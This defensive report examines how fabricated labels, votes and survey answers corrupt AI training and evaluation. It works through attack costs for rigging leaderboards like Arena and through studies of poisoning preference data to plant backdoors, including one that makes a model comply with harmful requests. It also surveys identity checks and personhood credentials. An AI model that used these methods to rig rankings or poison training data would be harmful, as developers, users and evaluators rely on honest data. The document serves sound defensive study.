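# Defending AI evaluation and labelling pipelines against cheap fabricated contributions

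## How fabricated contributions enter labelling and evaluation

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, depend on outside people to help train and evaluate them. During training, people write example answers and mark which of two outputs is better, and the developer adjusts the model to match. After training, other people compare the model with other models, write test questions for it and report its faults. The developer seldom knows who these people are. A *contribution* is any label, vote, answer, test question or report that an outside party submits to a labelling or evaluation pipeline.

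A *fabricated contribution* is one that does not come from the work or judgment it claims to come from, such as a model's answer that someone submits as their own. It may still be correct, and an honest *labeller* (a person whom the operator pays or invites to label data or judge model outputs) may make mistakes. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 155 researchers, mainly from natural language processing, in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, point out that model use matters less in a factual lookup task than in a study of human judgment. If a developer pays a labeller to choose the answer they prefer, and the labeller asks a chatbot, the developer gets the chatbot's choice instead of a person's.

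### Four pipelines and their contributors

Paid labelling supplies much of the training data. Companies such as Scale AI hire independent contractors and sell the results to AI developers, while academic researchers often use marketplaces such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Researchers also use these marketplaces for evaluation. Of the 100 researchers in the survey who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 58 had done so to evaluate model outputs and 38 to train models. By faking, a labeller can earn the same pay in a fraction of the time, or get work that requires a degree or a language they do not have. The operator pays for worthless data and may have to pay to collect it again. If nobody notices, the fabricated data harm the model or the study. Among 127 researchers who described the effects they saw or expected, 24 said that model-written answers are more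 alike than people's, so the data lose some of the variety that human answers provide.

Some sites rank finished models by public vote. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer before the site reveals the names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and Arena (2026) put its total above 82 million by June 2026. Voters are unpaid, so a faker gains only a different ranking. A developer may want its model ranked higher, and so may a gambler. The Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* put trading on AI prediction markets at around $20 million in August 2025. According to DeFi Rate, the December 2026 contracts on two such markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, pay out based on Arena's text leaderboard.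 This doesn't show that anyone has faked votes, but it does mean that the people who would like to move a ranking include strangers with no tie to any AI lab. Arena sells evaluations to AI labs, and that business depends on the ranking's credibility, which fake votes could damage.

Evaluators score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. Benchmark makers who need hard questions invite specialists to submit them, sometimes for prize money or authorship. A contributor can have a model write the question, the answer key or both. Reviewing these submissions takes up experts' time, and any fabricated material they miss distorts scores. If 50 of 1,000 answer keys are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores 95%, and a two-point gap between two strong models may come entirely from the bad keys. A contributor with a stake in one model could also submit questions which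 that model handles well.

Vulnerability and safety reports come from outsiders who look for security holes in software, or for ways to make a model produce harmful output. Many companies pay a bounty for each confirmed finding, and the finder gets public credit. A model can write a convincing report of a flaw that does not exist, and an engineer has to try to reproduce the flaw before dismissing it. Large numbers of these reports have already exhausted some maintainers of free software, but the worse harm is that they delay the review of real reports.

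### Contributors who look alike in the data

A log of contributions typically holds an answer, an account and a time, which makes it hard to tell who or what produced the answer. In 2022, two psychologists, Webb and Tangney, collected questionnaire responses on MTurk and concluded that fewer than 3% came from humans. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* recounts the argument that followed. Justin Sulik, a researcher in Munich, objected that the pair had counted people who never finished the questionnaire, and had attributed every failed *attention check* (a survey item with an obvious required answer, meant to catch careless or automated respondents) to a bot. Humans fail such checks at similar rates. Sulik expects 5% to 10% of online data to be junk, depending on the platform, and mostly blames careless people who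 are bored, badly paid and hurrying through a long form.

Leib Litman, a cofounder of the survey company CloudResearch, found another group behind MTurk accounts with a poor record. His team showed respondents pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, and 96% of the problematic respondents gave the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. Video interviews confirmed that real people were answering. Litman also found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold MTurk worker IDs. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes account owners in the United States and Europe who hire a worker elsewhere and split the wage. Someone working under a borrowed account may do the task with care, but the false identity matters when the operator has paid for a native speaker or a qualified lawyer.

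A person who pastes in model answers can still pass checks for being human, including a video interview. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions. In 2025, Sean Westwood, a professor of government at Dartmouth, built an agent that answered surveys with no human involved and evaded the usual checks. Sulik and Litman reply that such agents are possible but not yet common.

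Parties who want a particular result behave differently from all of these, because they aren't working for a wage. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulates an attacker who votes only after recognising the target model behind one of the two answers. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that "apathetic or arbitrary" voters can also shift rankings. But partisan votes do more damage than random ones. Suppose model A wins 600 of 1,000 genuine votes against model B. Adding 100 random votes that split evenly lowers A's share from 60% to about 59%, while adding 100 partisan votes for B lowers it to under 55%.

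Telling these contributors apart matters because the remedies differ. Better pay and a shorter form help with careless contributors, but do little against someone who already gets the answers from a chatbot in seconds, and nothing against a partisan, who may be willing to lose money.

### Cheap to produce, expensive to check

Before language models, the effort of writing an answer worked as a filter, because fakes made with little effort tended to be visibly bad. Suppose an honest answer takes 20 minutes to write and five minutes to check. An hour of writing then takes a reviewer 15 minutes to check. With a chatbot, the same contributor can submit an answer every minute, so an hour of submissions takes five hours to check. The reviewer could also use a model, but would then need to know how often that model is wrong.

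In the survey, 44 of the 100 researchers with experience of free-text crowdsourcing had seen model-written answers in their data. This figure counts researchers who noticed at least one case, so it doesn't measure the share of answers that were fabricated. It may well understate how many researchers received such answers, because the proportion was 60% among those with more than five years of experience, which suggests that newer researchers miss cases. Of the 44, 28 relied on an "AI-like" writing style and 28 on suspiciously fast completion (many used both). Only five used automated detection tools. Speed is a decent sign of low effort, whatever the cause, but judgements of style are subjective, and a contributor can prompt a model to write plainly.

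Of the 44 researchers who found model-written answers, 31 had built precautions into their studies. This is weaker evidence against precautions than it may seem, because anyone whose precautions worked perfectly would not be among the 44. A quarter of the 44 set the suspect answers aside for separate analysis, over half excluded them, and six kept them in the data with no special treatment. Thirteen took no action against the workers. Excluding answers on a weak signal can discard honest work, while doing nothing rewards faking and encourages more of it. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

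### Measuring a detector

Four quantities describe how well a check works. If 100 of 1,000 contributions are fabricated, the *base rate*, the share of all contributions that are fabricated before any filtering, is 10%. If a detector flags 80 of those 100, its *sensitivity*, the share of fabricated contributions that it flags, is 80%. If it also flags 45 of the 900 genuine contributions, its *false-positive rate*, the share of genuine contributions that it flags, is 5%. Its *precision*, the share of flagged contributions that are fabricated, is 80 out of 125, or 64%.

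With base rate b, sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, the general formula is

precision = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f).

Precision depends heavily on b, which the operator usually does not know. If only 10 of the 1,000 contributions are fabricated, the same detector flags eight of them and about 50 genuine ones, so precision drops to 14%. An operator who bans every flagged account would ban about six honest people for each faker.

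The formula can also be used backwards, to estimate base rates from failure rates. The Association for Psychological Science reports a 2026 preprint by Zhang and colleagues in which verified humans failed tests for AI use about 2% of the time, while respondents on Prolific, CloudResearch and MTurk failed 6%, 10% and 40% of the time. The 2% is a false-positive rate. If the tests caught every AI-made response, the base rates would be about 4%, 8% and 39%, and roughly a third of the flagged Prolific respondents would be false positives, compared with 3% of those on MTurk. If the tests caught only half, the base rates would be about double. Both estimates assume that honest platform users fail as rarely as the verified humans did, but careless ones may fail more often.

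### One party with many accounts

In a *Sybil attack*, one party poses as many independent contributors. Suppose reviewers check one answer in ten at random, always recognise a fabricated one, and ban the account behind it. An account that submits 60 fabricated answers has a 0.9⁶⁰ chance of avoiding a ban, or about 0.2%. If the same person spreads the 60 answers over twelve accounts, five to each, the reviewers do the same amount of work, but each account has a 59% chance of avoiding a ban, and about seven of the twelve survive.

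Public voting is vulnerable to fabricated votes because genuine voters cast so few each. The early data from Chiang and colleagues contain 243,329 votes from 90,051 users, an average of fewer than three per user. Three hundred votes from one account would therefore stand out, but the same number spread evenly across a hundred accounts would not. Arena's *FAQ* tells visitors they may vote as often as they like, so the site does not present a high vote count alone as a breach of the rules.

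### How votes become a ranking

Arena turns votes into scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical model that gives each competitor one number. If models A and B have scores a and b, then

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 0.2 gives 55%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so Chiang and colleagues fix one model's score at zero. In practice, the operator knows the votes but not the scores, so they look for the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable.

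With two models, the scores are simple to find because the gap between them equals the logarithm of the ratio of wins. If A beats B in 550 of 1,000 votes, the gap is ln(550/450), or about 0.2. A hundred fabricated votes for B would bring both models to 550 wins and reduce the gap to zero. Erasing a lead takes fewer fabricated votes when the models are closer. If A led by 505 to 495, ten would be enough.

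When many models are ranked, a vote also affects the scores of models that were not part of that comparison. Suppose model C has been compared only with B and has won half the time. The fit gives C the same score as B, so any fabricated vote that lowers B relative to the other models lowers C too. An operator who inspects only the votes involving the model whose score changed may therefore miss the fabricated votes that changed it.

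### The "Bulba Experts" project

The most detailed public account of fabrication in a commercial pipeline concerns Scale AI's work for Google. Sam Blum reported it in Inc. magazine in June 2025, in "Exclusive: Scale AI's Spam, Security Woes Plagued the Company While Serving Google", drawing on internal documents and interviews with former contractors. Scale was supposed to staff the "Bulba Experts" programme with experts in the relevant fields. "Bulba" was a code name for Bard, the Google chatbot that later became Gemini.

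Landymore's Futurism article, *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, reports Inc.'s finding that between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors on Scale's platforms Remotasks and Outlier filled a programme with what the documents call spam: "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes." Former contractors said Scale often paid for it anyway because reviewers could not catch everyone. A former queue manager, who reviewed and approved the work, said that clients required certain degrees but nobody verified them. The manager also recalled the team that assigned contractors "dumping" 800 spammers into one group, where they spammed every task. ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), a commentary on the Inc. article, quotes a former contributor as saying of the entry checks, "They had no authentication at the beginning."

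This case combines most of the difficulties described above. Careless, unqualified and model-written work arrived in the same queue. Some contractors whom Scale caught and removed came back through a VPN, a service that hides a user's location. Memos told staff to refuse or remove contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. That rule shuts out every honest worker in those countries, and contributors can evade it with a VPN. Supervisors were also advised to run entries through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect ChatGPT's writing. They could not have known how many flagged entries were genuine without the tool's false-positive rate on this kind of text and a rough estimate of how many entries were model-written.

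Scale has wrongly banned some workers. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, which follows a Business Insider investigation, describes company spreadsheets that labelled some workers as "cheating" and listed others as "mistakenly banned". The spreadsheets covered Scale's workforce more widely, so Bulba's error rate can't be calculated from them.

Scale spokesperson Joe Osborne told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers." His statement is compatible with much of what the contractors described, because Scale could have paid for gibberish and then filtered it out before delivery. In that case, Scale itself would have borne the loss in wages and reviewers' hours. The contractors saw the queue but not the data Scale delivered, and neither their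 testimony nor Osborne's statement establishes how much fabricated work reached Google's training data.

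## Estimating what an attack costs and what it can change

The operator of a pipeline like Scale's may never learn how much fabricated work got through, but can more easily estimate how much an attacker would have to submit to change something that matters, and what that would cost. The operator picks an outcome, such as a model rising one place in a ranking, and adds fabricated contributions to a copy of past data until that outcome occurs. The cost of those contributions is a baseline for comparing defences. A defence that raises the attacker's cost from $5 to $15 is rarely worth the trouble it causes honest contributors.

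### The cost formula

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, gives a formula for the bill:

total cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × account cost + N × cost per action + preparation cost.

N is the number of actions the attacker needs, and m is the number one account can take before the operator stops it. The brackets around N/m mean rounding up, because the attacker can only buy whole accounts. An action can be a vote or an *interaction*, which is sending a prompt and receiving two answers, whether or not a vote follows. Preparation is a one-time expense. Arena doesn't show which model wrote each answer, so the attacker first trains a classifier, a small program that recognises the target model's answers.

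To train a classifier for one prompt, Huang and colleagues collected 50 answers to it from each model. They priced this for ten proprietary and 20 open models, at 512 tokens (word fragments) per answer. The most expensive proprietary models they tested in 2024 cost $5 per million tokens, and the most expensive open ones cost $1.80. At those prices, the answers cost about 13 cents for each proprietary model and 5 cents for each open one, or $2.20 per prompt for all 30 models. They prepared 200 prompts, which brings the total to $440.

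Without defences, an attacker can use a single account as often as they like and each action costs almost nothing, so the whole attack costs about $440. Reusing one prompt could lower the cost, because the attacker would then need only one classifier. The live site already had bot detection and rate limits (caps on how many contributions one account may make in a given time), so the $440 figure does not apply to it. Arena's operators, who worked with Huang's team, said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking.

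### Votes and interactions

To find N, Huang and colleagues simulated attacks on 1,670,250 real votes from 477,322 users. The simulated attacker recognised the target model with 95% accuracy. After every 1,000 interactions, the researchers refitted the Bradley–Terry scores and checked the ranking. Moving the second-ranked model, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, to first place took 696 votes but 45,000 interactions.

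The two numbers differ so much because the attacker can't choose which models answer. The site picked pairs almost at random from roughly 130 models, so any one model appeared in about 1 of every 65 pairs, and the attacker had to send about 65 prompts for each useful vote. A newly released model appears more often. If it were in 10% of pairs, 696 votes would take about 7,000 interactions, at the time when people are most interested in the model's rank.

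The 696 votes are 0.04% of all the votes in the data, but 3.5% of the 20,071 votes that the Gemini model had collected. The second percentage is the better guide to how vulnerable a model is. Low-ranked models tend to have fewer votes and are easier to move. The lowest-ranked model in the simulation rose four places with 381 fabricated votes, while the fifth-ranked model needed 3,127 to rise four places to first. The gaps between neighbouring models also matter, since the fifth-ranked model needed only 322 fabricated votes to reach fourth.

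Making models slightly harder to recognise would not help much. When the researchers lowered the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 90%, the votes needed to lift a model 50 places rose from 1,246 to 1,383, and the interactions from 80,000 to 100,000.

### A worked example

Suppose an operator limits each account to 100 interactions, and an account costs $0.50. An attacker who wants to move the second-ranked model to first needs 450 accounts, which cost $225. Preparation costs another $440, bringing the total to $665.

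If the operator also rejects any prompt that someone has used before, the attacker needs a new classifier for every interaction, and 45,000 of them at $2.20 each cost $99,000. This includes the earlier $440, which covered the first 200 prompts. Adding $225 for the accounts brings the total to $99,225.

| Term | Value in the example | Origin of the value | Defences that change it |
|---|---|---|---|
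| Actions needed (N) | 45,000 interactions | Simulation on past votes | More genuine votes; a different ranking formula |
| Actions per account (m) | 100 | Assumed | Rate limits; spotting and banning suspicious voters |
| Account cost | $0.50 | Assumed | Login through a phone number, email address or other credential |
| Cost per action | About $0, or $2.20 with fresh prompts | Estimate from 2024 model prices | Fresh-prompt rule; a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop bots) for each action |
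| Preparation | $440 | Estimate from 2024 model prices | Little that an operator can do |

The two assumed values affect only the cost of accounts. Halving m doubles that cost, and so does doubling the price of an account. If each account allows ten interactions and costs $5, the attacker would pay $22,500 for accounts. Strict per-account limits can therefore matter a great deal when accounts are hard to get, even without a fresh-prompt rule.

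The result also depends on what the operator counts. If the limit of 100 applied only to votes, the attacker would need seven accounts, which would cost $3.50. The fresh-prompt rule has a similar weakness. If the operator compares only the prompts that come with votes, the attacker can send one prompt repeatedly until the target model appears, vote, and move on to the next prompt. That takes 696 prompts instead of 45,000, and costs about $1,500. Both rules therefore need to cover every interaction. But many honest visitors type the same greetings and common questions, so a strict fresh-prompt rule would throw out their votes too.

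Some attackers avoid the $2.20. A developer who wants to promote its own model can log the model's answers and look for a match, or train the model to leave a hidden mark in its text. The fresh-prompt rule then adds almost nothing to the $225 the developer spends on accounts.

Outsiders also have cheaper but less reliable methods. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) identified answers from most of the open-weight models they tested (models that anyone can download and run) with over 80% precision, without training a classifier for each prompt. However, a quarter of their test answers came from the target model. On a site with 130 models, fewer than 1% would, and a method with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate would have a precision below 10%. The attacker could raise precision by setting a stricter threshold, but would wait longer for a match. The $99,000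 is a fair estimate for an outsider who targets a proprietary model, but is probably too high for other attackers.

### Larger datasets

In the earlier example with two models, 100 fabricated votes erased a lead of 550 to 450. Erasing a lead of 5,500 to 4,500 would take 1,000. If each model's share of the genuine votes stays the same, an attacker needs ten times as many fabricated votes when there are ten times as many genuine ones.

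Fleisig and colleagues tested whether this holds when many models are ranked together. They used about 100,000 public Arena votes on 55 models, scaled the dataset from 25% to 200% of its original size, and manipulated about 10% of the votes each time. The largest possible rise for a model stayed about the same. The number of fabricated votes needed for a given rise therefore grows roughly in proportion to the dataset, and a larger dataset gives no protection beyond that increase.

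To make the larger datasets, the researchers drew repeatedly from the same 100,000 votes, which kept the gaps between models the same. But a real ranking gains new models as it grows, and if several of them have nearly equal scores, a small change in score can move a model past all of them. In the same experiments, the models easiest to move by strategic voting were those just below such a cluster.

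At the original size, a rise of two or three places took under 2% of the votes, or about 2,000. Arena's code and search rankings are about that size, but its main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, and 2% of that is 100,000. At 100 votes per account and $0.50 per account, the attacker's accounts would cost $10 for the smaller rankings and $500 for the larger one, which is still little protection.

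The 2% requirement is not directly comparable with the 0.04% that Huang's team found, because the two attackers vote differently. Huang's attacker votes only on pairs that include the target, while Fleisig's votes on every pair, since lowering a rival's score also helps the target. It is fairer to compare the 2% with Huang's 45,000 interactions, which equal 2.7% of the votes in that dataset.

### Opinion polls

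In an opinion poll of 1,600 people, a one-point lead is 16 respondents, so 17 added responses for the trailing candidate reverse it. Westwood (2025) did this calculation in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* for seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 fabricated responses would have changed which candidate was ahead, and between 55 and 97 would also have put the new result outside the poll's margin of error.

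Westwood's survey-answering agent completes a typical survey for about five cents, so fifty-two responses would cost about $2.60. If the survey pays $1.50 per response, they would also earn $78, so the attacker could make a profit while changing the result.

An attacker can make nearly every fabricated response favour their chosen outcome. When Westwood told the agent to favour the Republican party, the share of its responses that backed the Republican in a hypothetical 2028 election rose from 38% to 97%. The party affiliations it reported hardly changed, so a pollster checking whether the sample had the right mix of Democrats and Republicans would see nothing unusual.

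Averaging several polls gives limited protection. Westwood simulated a series of ten polls of 1,500 people each, in which an attacker reached only five. Fewer than 30 fabricated responses in each were enough to make a narrow lead look like a tie, and every poll stayed within the normal range of sampling error. At five cents each, the roughly 150 responses would cost about $7.50.

The five cents does not cover accounts, and an account can answer a poll only if the survey company selects it. Suppose the company invites a random 2% of its members to each poll. To place 52 responses, the attacker would need about 2,600 accounts, which would cost $1,300 at $0.50 each. Random selection raises the attacker's costs just as random pairing does on Arena. Polls that accept anyone who clicks on a link lack this protection. Polls that draw phone numbers or postal addresses at random are probably immune,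 according to Westwood, because an attacker can't volunteer for them.

### Training data

The effect of fabricated labels on a trained model is harder to predict. Researchers have to train a model on contaminated data and see how it behaves, because they cannot calculate the effect by counting votes.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied what one user could change in a chatbot using its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples, of which 200 simulated the attacker's ratings and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary feedback. The attacker could write prompts and rate the answers but could not edit them. On two-option questions about an invented animal, the model chose the false statement 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the attacker's prompts. In a similar test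 with false financial news, the model chose the false option 34% of the time with no fabricated ratings and 73% with 100 fabricated ratings among 10,000 genuine ones.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even with 2,000 fabricated examples out of 5,000, it did not repeat the false claims about the animal or the news. With 5,000 out of 10,000, it repeated them in 16% of its answers. Insecure code was the exception, as 200 fabricated examples out of 2,000 were enough to put a security flaw into 60% of the model's open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already tends to do is easier than overturning what it knows. A second training method also produced much smaller effects on the two-option questions about the animal.

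If each account can submit 100 ratings and the developer trains on every rating, an attacker needs two accounts to get 200 ratings into the training data. At the price assumed above, they cost $1 in total. If the developer instead trains on a random 1% of ratings, the attacker has to submit about 20,000, which takes 200 accounts and costs $100.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied preference labels, the records of which of two answers a person preferred. Their simulated attacker reversed some of the labels to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. The intended behaviour was complying with harmful requests. The researchers then trained models on the altered labels in two common ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model directly on the labelled pairs.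 The other method first trains a separate *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, then uses its scores to train the main model.

With DPO, reversing 2% of the pairs made the backdoor work every time in Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model tested. With a reward model, reversing even 5% had no meaningful effect. An attacker could also tamper with the previous training stage, in which the model learns from example answers. Corrupting 0.5% of the examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests, about 22 out of 4,500, reduced the share of reversed pairs needed under DPO to 1% or less. With a reward model, tampering with both stages worked, although tampering with either one alone had failed. An operator who estimates the cost of attacking each stage separately may therefore conclude that both are safe when attacking them together is cheap.

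Results also vary widely between models. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered 3% of the preference data for 22 models so that a trigger phrase would make them mention a chosen brand or political topic. Averaged over four such targets, the increase in mentions ranged from under one percentage point in the most resistant model to about 82 points in the most vulnerable. Larger models were not consistently safer. A developer therefore needs to test its own model and can't rely on a figure from someone else's.

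Researchers disagree about how far a larger training set protects a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models from scratch on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. They needed nearly the same number of malicious documents to plant a backdoor at every size, and saw the same pattern when they trained existing models further. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that as few as 250 documents can be enough. By contrast, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, cite a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues in which the number of fabricated preference pairs an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

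For reversed labels, Yang and colleagues prove a minimum in a simplified version of DPO:

number of reversed labels ≥ ‖g‖/(2β).

Here ‖g‖ measures how strongly the original training data pull the model away from the behaviour the attacker wants, and β is a training setting that limits how far one label can move the model. If many genuine labels contradict the attacker, ‖g‖ is large and the attack needs many reversals. But ‖g‖ can be small, no matter how large the dataset is, if few labels concern the attacker's subject.

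This may explain much of the disagreement. In Hillel's experiments, the number of fabricated ratings mattered more than their share, and the researchers suggest that genuine ratings on other subjects do little to offset the fabricated ones. But on Arena, every genuine vote between two models helps offset fabricated votes between them. So more data should protect an overall ranking or a poll's headline result better than it protects a model's answers on an obscure topic, or its response to a phrase that almost never occurs in genuine data.

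### Limits of cost estimates

The formula applies to an attacker who has to buy everything, but a company promoting its own model may already have staff, accounts and a record of the model's answers. Huang and colleagues accept that a well-resourced attacker is almost impossible to stop, because it could hire many real people to vote. At one minute each, 45,000 interactions would take 750 hours and cost $3,750 at an assumed wage of $5 an hour. If those people can recognise the target without a classifier, the attack costs a small fraction of $99,000, though a government could easily afford either amount.

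Attacks also get cheaper as model prices fall. If model prices dropped by 90%, fresh prompts for 45,000 interactions would cost $9,900 instead of $99,000. To make the attack as expensive as before through size alone, the ranking would need about ten times as many genuine votes. Westwood describes the survey costs as a snapshot and notes that the cost of an extra response approaches zero when the agent runs an open model on the attacker's own computer. Cheaper models do not make phone numbers or human working time cheaper, so defences that depend on those should stay useful longer. An operator who relies on computing costs to deter attacks needs to redo the estimate whenever model prices change.

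An attacker's gain is often harder to estimate than the cost. It is easy to calculate for someone who fakes surveys for money. Each response earns about $1.45 after costs, so a $10 account pays for itself after seven surveys, and an operator who reliably bans fakers before then makes the fraud unprofitable. That calculation does not apply to partisans. How much a gambler would spend depends on the bets available, and the AI prediction markets are large enough that some people could probably recover $665 easily.

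The operator's loss may be much larger than the attacker's gain, and may go unnoticed for a long time. In the experiment with the invented animal, the model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who watched only such scores could release the altered model without noticing the change. Nobody can predict how much that would harm the developer or its users, but an operator can still set a target for the effort an attack should require. For example, the target could be that moving a leading model up one place takes at least 1,000 accounts. For the attack that needs 45,000 interactions, that means limiting each account to 45.

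## Checking who is contributing

A cap of 45 interactions per account protects a ranking only if an attacker can't easily get more accounts, so operators check who is behind each account. A check can support three separate claims: that the contributor is a human, that this human has only one account, and that this human is doing the work. For example, a student who opens ten accounts with ten email addresses is human but has more than one account, and a lawyer who passes a face check and then lets a chatbot answer has only one account but isn't doing the work.

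The most important claim to check about contributors varies between pipelines. A public vote depends mainly on each person having only one account, because a single voter who asks a chatbot for advice barely changes the result. A company that pays for a lawyer's judgement mainly needs to know that the lawyer does the work, and has less reason to worry about a second account.

### What common checks establish

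An email login is very weak evidence of who is contributing. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* lists a shop selling Gmail accounts from about $1.37 each. At that price, the 450 accounts in the earlier Arena example would cost about $617. Phone numbers are somewhat better evidence, but Adler and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personhood credentials* that virtual numbers have made them less reliable. They conclude that email addresses, phone numbers and even hardware security keys are too easy to collect to show that two accounts belong to different people.

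Document and face checks are stronger. The contributor uploads an identity document and a photo or video of their face, and the platform compares the two. It can also refuse a second account that uses the same document. However, AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of a person holding a driving licence, and Adler and colleagues note that fraudsters also buy photos of real people holding their passports. Platforms can pay to check a licence against official American records, which catches some forgeries, but in 2024 that service did not compare the photo.

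Location and device signals can reveal that twenty accounts share one computer, or that someone is using a Canadian account from another country. Both patterns can be innocent, since families share computers and people travel, so they are a better reason for a closer look than for a ban. These signals also don't show that a contributor is human.

Verasight, a survey company, describes its checks in *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025), a reply to Westwood's paper. Members need a US mobile number from a paid carrier, and the company compares their details with public records such as the voter file. It also checks that they answer from the place where they registered, and that facts such as family size don't change implausibly between surveys. Matching members to public records makes it hard to invent many of them, because each one needs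 matching records. But this works only where such records are available, and people who neither vote nor own a car are harder to match. Matching also does little to stop a real member from letting an agent answer. Verasight considers it extremely unlikely that an agent could pass every check, but it has a commercial interest in this claim and offers no test of it.

To learn who is doing the work, an operator has to check again during it, for example by asking for a new face video or recording the screen. A face video shows that the account holder is present at that moment, but not where the answers come from.

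| Check | Is it a human? | One account each? | Who does the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email or phone login | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | No evidence |
| Document and face check at sign-up | Good evidence, though AI-made images can pass | Good evidence, if the platform compares new accounts with old ones | No evidence after sign-up |
| Location and device signals | No evidence | Can reveal accounts that share a device | Can reveal that an account has changed hands |
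| Matching to public records | Shows that a person with these details exists | Makes invented people harder to add | No evidence |
| Repeated face checks during work | Good evidence at the moment of the check | Good evidence, if the platform compares accounts | Shows who is present, but not who writes the answers |
| Proof of personhood | Good evidence when the person enrols | Good evidence, within one issuer | No evidence |

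### Why somebody has to vouch for people

*Proof of personhood*, in the last row of the table, is a credential showing that an account belongs to a distinct human, ideally without revealing which one. Somebody has to issue it, for a reason given in John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002). The paper studies peer-to-peer networks, in which computers owned by strangers rely on one another. These networks protect themselves by spreading a job over several computers, but this fails if one person secretly owns them all. Douceur showed that without a central authority to certify identities, one party can always present many identities, except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination.

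If an operator makes every account solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop a minute, someone with 100 laptops can run 100 accounts, so the test works only if everyone has about the same computing power. It also works only if all accounts solve their puzzles at the same time, because otherwise one laptop can solve them in turn. A harder puzzle doesn't help, because it shuts out people with old phones long before it stops an attacker with rented servers. Asking members to vouch for new ones doesn't help either if some existing members are fake.

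An authority makes a defence possible, but only if it certifies each participant just once. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring this. The survey also found that about half of the papers it covered either recommended certification or stated the problem without solving it. For a labelling company, the authority is usually a government that issues passports, together with a firm that checks them, so mistakes by either weaken the company's defence.

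### Personhood credentials and World ID

Adler and colleagues propose a *personhood credential*, a form of proof of personhood meant to supply this authority without recording what everyone does online. They based the idea on their judgement that AI systems in 2024 could not appear in person as a human or forge advanced cryptography.

An issuer, which might be a government office that already knows a person by their tax number, gives that person one credential to keep on a device such as a phone. When the person joins a website, the device proves mathematically that it holds a valid credential, without revealing which one, and supplies a pseudonym for that site. If the same person tries to open a second account there, the device produces the same pseudonym, so the site can refuse it. Other sites receive different pseudonyms, so they can't combine their records to follow the person, and the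 issuer can't see where the person uses the credential.

This also makes bans last longer, because a banned contractor who came back through a VPN, as some of Scale's did, would return under the same pseudonym. Each person can get only one credential per issuer, so an operator who accepts five issuers may have to tolerate up to five accounts per person. That is still far fewer than the hundreds an attack on a large ranking can require.

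The best-known working system is World ID, from Tools for Humanity, a company cofounded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to Zonebourse's *Sam Altman veut scanner vos yeux pour sauver Internet des IA*, a metal sphere called the Orb scans a person's iris and converts the image into an anonymous identifier. A website can then confirm that a user is a distinct human without receiving a name or address. World also offers a middle level that reads the chip in an official identity document, and a basic level that needs only a selfie. An operator who accepts World ID has to decide which level to require, since a selfie is much weaker evidence that someone has not enrolled before.

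By April 2026, 18 million people had scanned their irises for World ID and used their credentials 150 million times, according to a company executive quoted in Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren't buying it*. In June, Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reported layoffs, new fees for apps that use the service, and plans to shrink in most countries and concentrate on five. It also reported 450 million sign-ups, which is too many to be a count of iris scans. In October the company launched tools for banks. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes them as combining liveness checks, cryptographic credentials and verification of AI agents.

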